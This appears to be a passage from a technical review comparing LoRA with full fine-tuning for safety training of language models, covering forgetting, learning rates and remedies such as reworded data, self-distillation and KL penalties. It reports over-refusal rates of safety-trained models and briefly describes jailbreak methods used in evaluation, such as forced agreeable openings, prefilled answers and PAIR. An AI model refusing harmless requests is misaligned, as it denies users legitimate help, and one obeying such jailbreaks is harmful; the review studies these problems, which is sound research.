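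The gentler settings reduced forgetting the least on Llama-3.2-1B with IFEval, where they removed 81% of it. On Llama-3.1-8B with MMLU, they removed all of it and also produced a larger gain on the new task. The largest reduction in new-task gain was 4.4 points, on Llama-3.1-8B with IFEval. On the tool-use task, the gains differed by one point, or one question out of 97.

The high learning rate for the 7B and 8B models was 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same as in the safety-tax experiments. This makes it more likely that the learning rate contributed to the safety tax, though those experiments used reasoning models and refusals.

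Joshi and colleagues then ran a wider search on Qwen2.5-7B, with seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes. The new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. They measured earlier abilities in nine areas, including mathematics, coding and resistance to jailbreaks.

On chemistry, the settings with the highest U gained 34.6 points with 1.4 points of forgetting. Picking settings by the chemistry score alone added 2.2 points of gain but 7.1 points of forgetting. For tool use, both rules chose the same settings. The bar exam was harder to learn without forgetting. The best settings gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9, and limiting forgetting to two points reduced the gain to 7.3. Careful tuning therefore doesn't always remove the trade-off between gain and forgetting. A search on Qwen2.5-14B led to the same main conclusions.

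Most of the lost performance was on tests that require a written answer. At the highest learning rate, scores on these tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests where the model only chooses among fixed options. The models had probably kept much of their knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. Safety training may have a similar effect, since Llama's accuracy on written MMLU answers fell below chance in Mou and colleagues' experiments.

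Neither the training loss nor how much the weights changed distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others, so researchers have to test directly for the abilities the model had before fine-tuning. Severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it.

This is a problem for the linear model of forgetting, in which stopping early can protect the old task. In that model, training at a lower learning rate follows almost the same path more slowly, so it should barely change the trade-off. Rofin and colleagues' explanation fits better. They propose that large steps change a model's internal representations more for the same reduction in loss.

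The study has two main limits for anyone comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. It didn't test low-rank training, so LoRA might improve as much as full fine-tuning does with careful tuning. It also didn't train models to refuse. A lower learning rate may reduce over-refusal less than other kinds of forgetting, because over-refusal comes partly from what the model is learning. Smaller steps may just take longer to produce the same over-refusal.

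### Severe losses at a low rate

Mou and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the lowest rate Joshi and colleagues tried. Refusal training still made the MMLU scores of Llama and Mistral collapse. LoRA, with the recommended ratio and the same data, kept both scores within four points of their starting values. Of the experiments on safety data, this is the best evidence that training every weight adds to the loss of capability.

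The comparison doesn't establish whether the gap comes from the method or the training settings, because the fully tuned models were also safer. An earlier checkpoint of the fully tuned Llama might have matched the LoRA version's attack success rate while keeping most of its MMLU score. Testing a few intermediate checkpoints would have answered this.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B to be safer and then fine-tuned all its weights on Alpaca's general instructions. Raising the learning rate during this fine-tuning from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ made the model only slightly less safe, but its responses became much less helpful, as scored by a separate model. Both runs used full fine-tuning, so the extra damage came from the higher learning rate.

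They also fine-tuned Mistral in 48 ways, using full fine-tuning or LoRA, several learning rates, one or two epochs, and either Alpaca or GSM8K. For each run they measured how far the model's output had moved from that of its starting point, using KL divergence per token. This is the average of

log(p_new / p_old)

over the tokens the new model writes, where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old models give each token. If the divergence is 0.3, the new model gives its own tokens about 1.35 times the probability that the old model does, on a geometric average.

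Helpfulness collapsed once the divergence passed about 0.3, in both full fine-tuning and LoRA runs. This suggests that how far a model moves matters more than which parameters are trained. LoRA could still be safer in practice, since it usually moves the model less at the same learning rate. But a researcher could get some of that protection with full fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate.

LoRA did not prevent severe forgetting in another experiment by Sabbaghi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with reinforcement learning and then on 25,000 coding examples. They chose LoRA for the coding stage because full fine-tuning had substantially reduced the model's mathematics performance. With a rank-16 adapter and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, accuracy on MATH-500 still fell from 73.0% to 42.3%.

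### When LoRA does worse

The usual ranking also fails for some models and datasets. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on refusals, LoRA offered no good trade-off between safety and general ability. They measured safety on StrongREJECT and general ability on three short language tests: COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event), MultiRC (reading comprehension) and CB (judging whether a text supports a statement). The paper gives no scores in its text and doesn't claim that full fine-tuning did better.

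Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute the failure to task dimension, since following instructions may use fewer directions in the weights than reasoning does. The larger chat models that Mou and colleagues trained with LoRA kept nearly all their general ability, which is a problem for this explanation. But the test of general ability included mathematics and coding, which may use more directions than COPA or CB.

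Model size is at least as plausible an explanation for the gap. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, LoRA lowered the smallest model's reasoning score but not the largest model's. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on GSM8K and found that the larger ones forgot less. The safety data and learning rates differed too. Training Qwen2-1.5B and a 7B model from the same family on the same refusals, at several learning rates each, would separate the effect of size from the other explanations.

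In another case, LoRA reduced a model's existing safety more than full fine-tuning did. Zong and colleagues examined LLaVA-v1.5, a model built by training the language model Vicuna on images and text. This training weakened Vicuna's refusals. The table gives the share of AdvBench's harmful requests that the models did not refuse. In the "agreeable opening" rows, the requests also included an instruction to begin the answer with "Absolutely, here's".

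| Model and test | Vicuna (%) | Full (%) | LoRA (%) | Full, cleaned data (%) | LoRA, cleaned data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, plain request | 3.3 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 7B, agreeable opening | 69.4 | 78.3 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| 13B, plain request | 0.4 | 2.1 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 13B, agreeable opening | 49.8 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 63.5 | 63.3 |

Before Zong and colleagues cleaned the data, LoRA was less safe than full-parameter fine-tuning in every row of the table. A classifier flagged 247 training examples as harmful, less than 0.1% of the total. After the researchers removed these examples and retrained, the two methods were nearly equally safe. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. A relatively high learning rate for LoRA could have the same effect.

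Data has the strongest support of the three explanations, because the gap nearly disappeared when Zong and colleagues changed only the data. That experiment concerns the loss of existing safety. When they added safety data instead, neither method had a consistent advantage. When they added it afterwards, attacks with an agreeable opening succeeded 13.1% of the time with full fine-tuning and 12.3% with LoRA on the 7B model, but 6.2% and 9.8% on the 13B model.

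### A fair comparison

Research on LoRA has had a similar problem. *Learning Rate Matters* retests nine LoRA variants that had reportedly beaten the original, often in comparisons with fixed or barely tuned settings. It searches over learning rate, batch size, rank and training length, and the conclusion in its title is that ordinary LoRA "may suffice". New methods usually get more tuning than their baselines, and a full fine-tuning baseline can also be under-tuned.

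A fair test of full fine-tuning against LoRA would follow these steps:

1. Search for the best learning rate separately for each method, with the same number of trials. LoRA's range should be about ten times higher. If the best result is at the edge of a range, extend it.
2. Save checkpoints throughout training, including several in the first epoch, and test the same number for each method.
3. Compare general ability at the same attack success rate.
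4. Report over-refusal separately, on harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.
5. Repeat the chosen runs with several random seeds.
6. Choose settings and checkpoints on one set of prompts and report results on another.

The third step matters because general ability usually falls as safety improves. Suppose a researcher trains one model both ways and gets the results below, which are invented for this example. Lower is better for attack success and over-refusal.

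| Steps | Full: attack success (%) | Full: accuracy (%) | Full: over-refusal (%) | LoRA: attack success (%) | LoRA: accuracy (%) | LoRA: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 72 | 5 | 40 | 72 | 5 |
| 50 | 16 | 72 | 12 | 30 | 72 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 71 | 24 | 20 | 71 | 9 |
| 200 | 3 | 67 | 38 | 12 | 70 | 12 |
| 400 | 1 | 60 | 55 | 8 | 69 | 15 |

At LoRA's final attack success rate of 8%, full fine-tuning is two points more accurate than LoRA. It reached that rate after only 100 steps, when its accuracy was 71%. Its accuracy then fell, and at the final checkpoint LoRA is nine points more accurate, so a paper that compared only final checkpoints might report that LoRA avoids most of the forgetting.

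Comparing checkpoints on the Pareto frontier leads to the same conclusion without requiring a target. A checkpoint is on the frontier if no other checkpoint beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. For attack success and accuracy, all the checkpoints on the frontier come from full fine-tuning. If a developer needed an attack success rate of 5%, full fine-tuning's accuracy would be an estimated 68.6%, based on linear interpolation between the checkpoints at 100 and 200 steps. The LoRA run never reaches a 5% attack success rate, so it would need more steps or a higher learning rate.

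At an attack success rate of 8%, models trained with LoRA refuse 15% of harmless prompts, compared with 24% for fully fine-tuned models. This difference would not show up in a single score that combined accuracy and over-refusal, and the best choice of method depends on how the developer plans to use the model.

The learning rate could reverse the ranking again. If both runs used the same rate, LoRA's was probably too low. A second LoRA run at ten times the rate might reach 8% with 72% accuracy, which would put LoRA ahead at equal safety. Comparing checkpoints from a single run of each method is therefore not enough to show that the gap comes from the method.

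Small gaps also need repeated runs. On 500 mathematics problems, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so the two-point lead in the example could easily be chance. Testing more checkpoints for one method and keeping the best score gives that method an unfair advantage. If the scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten would be about 3.1 points too high on average, and the best of five about 2.3. Checkpoints from the same run have correlated errors, so the real bias would be smaller.

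The safety scores need checking as well. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on several ordinary tasks. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The measured effect of training on safety also varied with the judge and the set of harmful prompts. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings by a capability target before comparing safety. For safety training, the target could be an attack success rate, but researchers should still read a sample of answers and use a second judge.

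A full search takes a lot of compute, but Joshi and colleagues found a shorter one that tests four settings per task instead of 21. They started with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If earlier abilities fell by more than two points, they tried a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. This search found the best settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam had a U 2.7 points below the best.

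They also reduced the amount of testing needed. On all three tasks, scores on MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest (a set of harmful and harmless prompts) led to the same choice of settings as scores in all nine areas. A safety experiment could use a similar short list, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to detect over-refusal.

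## Reducing the costs while training every weight

Besides lowering the learning rate, researchers have tried to make full fine-tuning less damaging by changing the training data, adding a term to the loss, and replacing imitation with reinforcement learning. Some of the best results come from training on text the model writes itself. In one set of experiments, five fully tuned models became much safer and lost an average of only 0.4 points in reasoning. Adding general data, a common remedy, protects ability less reliably and often makes the model less safe.

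### Adding general data

Mixing ordinary instructions and helpful answers into the safety data helps preserve normal behaviour, because the loss on those examples rises if a weight change makes the model refuse ordinary requests. But the same examples also train the model to comply, which can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Mou and colleagues tested which general data to add and how much. They first combined SafeEdit's jailbreaks with one of three instruction datasets (OpenOrca, LIMA or UltraChat) and fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture. LIMA produced the safest models but also the largest loss of general ability. OpenOrca caused the smallest loss but improved safety less. LIMA has only about 1,000 examples, so its result may reflect the amount of general data rather than the kind.

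They then kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and added 4,000 to 20,000 general examples from OpenOrca. More general data preserved more ability but weakened the safety gain, and no ratio avoided the trade-off. The table shows how results changed when they added 12,000 general examples to full refusal training.

| Model | WildJailbreak attack success (%) | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
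| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.05 → 16.25 | 6.64 → 6.80 | 67.22 → 68.84 | 60.4 → 61.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 → 15.30 | 6.06 → 7.10 | 9.34 → 63.41 | 32.6 → 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 → 29.35 | 3.08 → 5.83 | 6.25 → 55.50 | 0.4 → 14.4 |

The general data brought MMLU scores back up on Llama and Mistral. But Llama's attack success rate was 18.3% before any safety training, so the mixture left it only three points safer on this test. The tradeoff was worse for Qwen, whose attack success rate rose by 16 points while its MATH-500 score rose by one point and stayed about ten points below the original. The mixed models did better on SG-Bench and SALAD-Bench, where 2% to 5% of attacks succeeded. With DPO, mixed data left Llama with a 21.15% attack success rate on WildJailbreak, which was higher than before safety training.

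Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, found a similar loss of safety with different data. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples raised its StrongREJECT safety score from 56.6 to 97.3. When they added 10,000 general examples, the score reached only 71.4. The general data recovered little of the model's lost ability to follow precise instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 57.1 after safety training and was 58.6 with the mixture. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture lowered IFEval further, from 57.3 to 53.4. It also raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 4 hours 5 minutes, because the general examples were much longer.

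### Rewording the safety data

General data often come from another model, as do most safety responses. Xie and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar style of the safety responses causes much of the forgetting. Their remedy, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model being trained put each safety example into its own words before training, rewording the reasoning and the answer separately. If a rewording exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it, a filter rejects it and training uses the original text.

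Xie and colleagues fully fine-tuned s1.1-7B on the original and reworded versions of three datasets, with the same settings. Before training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original (%) | Reasoning, reworded (%) | Safe answers, original (%) | Safe answers, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
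| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewording recovered 77% of the reasoning loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The best of these models still scored nine points below the original on reasoning. With DirectRefusal, rewording reduced safety mostly on jailbreaks, and safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. On the 32-billion-parameter version, rewording raised the reasoning average from 47.0 to 60.1, compared with 68.4 before training, and lowered safe answers on WildJailbreak from 91.6% to 82.0%.

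In another test, they kept the training set at 600 examples and raised the reworded share from 0% to 100%. MATH-500 accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Elsewhere they report 16.4% for 600 original examples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but accuracy clearly improved.

Rewording takes little compute, because the model generates only about 1,000 short texts once. A developer might need fewer, since training on ten original STAR-1 examples gave 98.2% safe answers, about the same as training on 1,000. But the ten-example model answered only 30.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so using very little safety data does not prevent over-refusal.

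### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Rewording helps if a model changes less when it learns a response that was already likely. Suppose a model refuses a request 10% of the time, using wording A in 9% of its responses and wording B in 1%. Training that rewards any refusal can make the model always refuse by raising both in proportion, to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one, in nats, is then log(1/0.10) = 2.3. Training on examples that all use wording B also makes the model always refuse, but it moves the model to 100% B, and the divergence is twice as large, at log(1/0.01) = 4.6.

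Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this explains why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. They rewarded only correct answers, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. They measured forgetting on six other benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning lost earlier abilities to reach similar scores. They compared the best trade-offs from many runs, so one badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

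Across both methods, forgetting rose with the KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image network that had to label digits as even or odd. In the image network, the size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. Every training method produced full-rank updates in that network, which counts against the idea that such updates must cause severe forgetting.

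For the image network, any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels required the smallest divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate test on the chemistry questions, training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked about as well as reinforcement learning that also penalized wrong ones. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the responses the model learns from, not from the algorithm.

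The link between divergence and forgetting may be weaker in other settings. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. Some of its models diverged more and forgot less. Neither result establishes how much divergence is safe in refusal training, where a model that used to comply has to change its responses to harmful prompts a great deal.

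### Learning from the model's own attempts

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to safety. Its method, OPSA, uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives a hidden instruction to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The model in training receives only the user's request and writes its own response. At every token of that response, the loss compares the two models' probabilities. Most tokens need little correction, so training concentrates on the few where the probabilities differ substantially, such as an opening "Sure".

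Fu and colleagues picked the instruction for harmful requests from 30 candidates, based on how often each turned an unsafe response into a safe one. They compared OPSA with two supervised methods. SafeChain trains on responses from a larger model, and ThinkSafe trains on a fixed set of safe responses that the model itself wrote earlier. All three methods trained every weight at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, on prompts from the same source. The table gives averages over five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

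| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Refusal of harmless jailbreak look-alikes (%) | Reasoning and coding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

These results are good evidence that full fine-tuning can add a lot of safety with little loss of reasoning. However, OPSA's over-refusal rate was still far above the original models'. It was lower than ThinkSafe's on average, but on Qwen3-1.7B it reached 20.8%, compared with 7.6% for ThinkSafe. The selected instruction may account for part of OPSA's lead.

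OPSA's resistance to jailbreaks depended on the attack. When an attacker wrote the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all five models, and on two of them none of these attacks succeeded. Against PAIR, in which another model keeps revising the attack based on the responses, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five.

OPSA takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the model has to write new responses throughout training and the teacher has to process each one. *EOPSA* (2026) found that about 8% of the tokens accounted for about 80% of the loss in this kind of training, and it trains only on tokens that matter for safety. *PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy. It reports less over-refusal and better-preserved abilities than methods that imitate fixed examples.

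### Penalizing divergence directly

A developer who wants to keep supervised training can add the divergence to the loss:

L = L_SFT + β KL(p_new(· | x) ‖ p_old(· | x)).

L_SFT is the usual loss on the training responses, p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the tuned and original models assign to responses to a prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reinforcement learning often uses the same penalty. In Sabbaghi and colleagues' version, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the model's divergence from a reference model.

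In refusal training, the penalty can work against safety. In a simplified case where a model can only refuse or comply, and the original model refuses a harmful request 1% of the time, the loss is lowest when the new model refuses 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1, but only about 28% of the time with β = 1. Applying the penalty only to harmless prompts would avoid this conflict.

*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) combined the penalty with extra training on ordinary web text. The experiments fine-tuned Qwen models with LoRA on tasks such as simplifying text and writing headlines. Plain LoRA severely damaged the models' general abilities, even though the adapters had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. The combined method almost eliminated the damage without hurting the new skills. This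 is encouraging for full fine-tuning, but the experiments trained only adapters and used no safety data.

The penalty requires an extra pass through the original model. Riemer and colleagues estimate that this increases the computation for full fine-tuning by half. The increase is closer to a third if calculating gradients takes twice as much computation as producing the output, as it does for a large weight matrix. With full fine-tuning, the penalty also requires a separate copy of the original weights, which takes about 14 GB for a seven-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. LoRA doesn't need this copy because switching off the adapter restores the original model.

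DPO suggests a limit to this approach. Its loss is derived from a reward objective with a KL penalty, yet full-parameter DPO still made Llama's and Mistral's MMLU scores collapse in Mou and colleagues' experiments. DPO compares the model with its frozen copy only on the training pairs, which does little to keep its answers to multiple-choice questions from changing.

### Rewarding safety and ability together

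Sun, Liu and colleagues' training method, SAVeR², uses reinforcement learning to reward both safety and ability. After a short supervised stage with 100 prompts, it trains the model on a mixture of harmful requests and reasoning problems. Software checks the model's mathematics answers and runs its code. For harmful requests, GPT-4o scores whether the reasoning considers safety, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers safe help. The researchers call all these rewards "verifiable", but the safety scores, unlike the mathematics scores, depend on GPT-4o's judgment.

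SAVeR² also changes the gradient when safety and reasoning conflict. With g_s and g_r as the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses, it replaces g_s with

g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

For example, if g_s = (3, −2) and g_r = (0, 1), their dot product is −2, so a step that improves safety would make reasoning worse. The formula changes g_s to (3, 0), which removes the conflict and keeps the rest of the safety update. This protects reasoning only for small steps, and only on the kinds of problems included in training.

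The table gives average scores for DeepSeek-R1 distilled models before and after SAVeR². The 14B model's safety average before training is 60.80, calculated from its eight individual scores, but the paper reports it as 65.80.

| Model | Safety average | Reasoning, coding and knowledge average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.98 → 82.66 | 45.94 → 47.39 |
| 7B | 44.03 → 92.80 | 65.50 → 64.82 |
| 14B | 60.80 → 94.28 | 73.35 → 73.84 |

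The gradient correction may have contributed little to these results. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 instead of 93.1 on MATH-500 and 32.5 instead of 33.7 on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out the general reasoning data also lowered the MATH-500 score to 90.6 and lowered the LiveCodeBench score to 30.1.

Safety training changed the 7B model's reasoning ability only slightly, but over-refusal is a more serious problem. The model's safety scores in the main results match those of a version trained without harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. That version refused 47.7% of the harmless prompts in three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Adding the look-alike prompts to training cut the rate to 22.3%, but also lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 95.6%.

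SAVeR² needs far more hardware than ordinary refusal training. Training took up to 160 steps on eight H200 GPUs for the smaller models, and 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei processors for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters.

A simpler version of gradient correction works with supervised training and DPO. Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculate gradients on small sets of general examples and remove any part of the safety gradient that lies along those gradients, whether or not it conflicts with them. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the IFEval score after refusal training from 57.3 to 63.0, close to the original 64.3, but lowered the StrongREJECT score from 90.5 to 87.4. Training took 2 hours 56 minutes, less time than training with general data mixed in. The method mainly protects the abilities that its examples represent. In the DPO runs, examples about truthfulness restored most of the model's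 lost factual recall but lowered its IFEval score.

### Repairing a model after training

Developers can also use weight merging, which averages the tuned weights with the original ones, to recover some ability without changing how they train. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama, its IFEval score rose from 57.1 to 64.0, but its StrongREJECT safety score fell from 97.3 to 77.3.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses the original and fine-tuned models together without changing either. The tuned model answers first, and the original model then writes the final answer with that response in its prompt. On mathematics, coding and nutrition tasks, this recovered 94.2% of the general ability lost in fine-tuning and kept 92.0% of the new skill. Every query needs two responses, which takes more compute. The method would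 also need testing before anyone used it for safety, since an unsafe original model could comply with a harmful request even with the tuned model's refusal in its prompt.

### Applying the same remedy to LoRA

Researchers need four runs to separate the effect of a remedy from the effect of restricting the weights: full fine-tuning and LoRA, each with and without the remedy. Xie and colleagues did all four to test reworded data as the remedy, training s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal. Their LoRA runs used a rank-16 adapter on a compressed model (QLoRA).

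| Training | Reasoning, original (%) | Reasoning, reworded (%) | Safe answers, original (%) | Safe answers, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| QLoRA | 58.0 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 98.7 |

With reworded data, QLoRA was slightly safer than full fine-tuning and 10.5 points better at reasoning. The 39.5-point gap with the original data is not a useful measure, because that QLoRA model was no safer after training. Its scores on GSM8K, the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and all three sets of harmful prompts matched the untrained model's to one decimal place. Either training had almost no effect or the paper repeated the untrained model's figures.

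The 10.5-point gap may also reflect training settings. Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for five epochs, and QLoRA used 10⁻⁵ for 15. LoRA usually needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but here its rate was a fifth as high. Full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might have preserved more of the model's reasoning ability.

Evidence on the other remedies is less complete. Mou and colleagues never trained LoRA on mixed data, so general data might have weakened its safety too. Zong and colleagues added general data to both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and neither method was consistently better on over-refusal. Fu and colleagues report that ThinkSafe, which uses self-written responses, had stronger results with full fine-tuning than in its published LoRA version. There appears to be no matched comparison of full fine-tuning and LoRA for safety training with KL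 penalties or SAVeR².

Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning without any remedy for forgetting, and their results differ from Mou and colleagues'. They trained Llama and Qwen with refusal training, DPO, and both in sequence. LoRA had the lower IFEval score in five of the six comparisons. After both stages, Llama's score fell from 67.3 to 16.8 with LoRA and to 43.3 with full fine-tuning. An adapter can therefore need protection from forgetting as much as a fully tuned model does.
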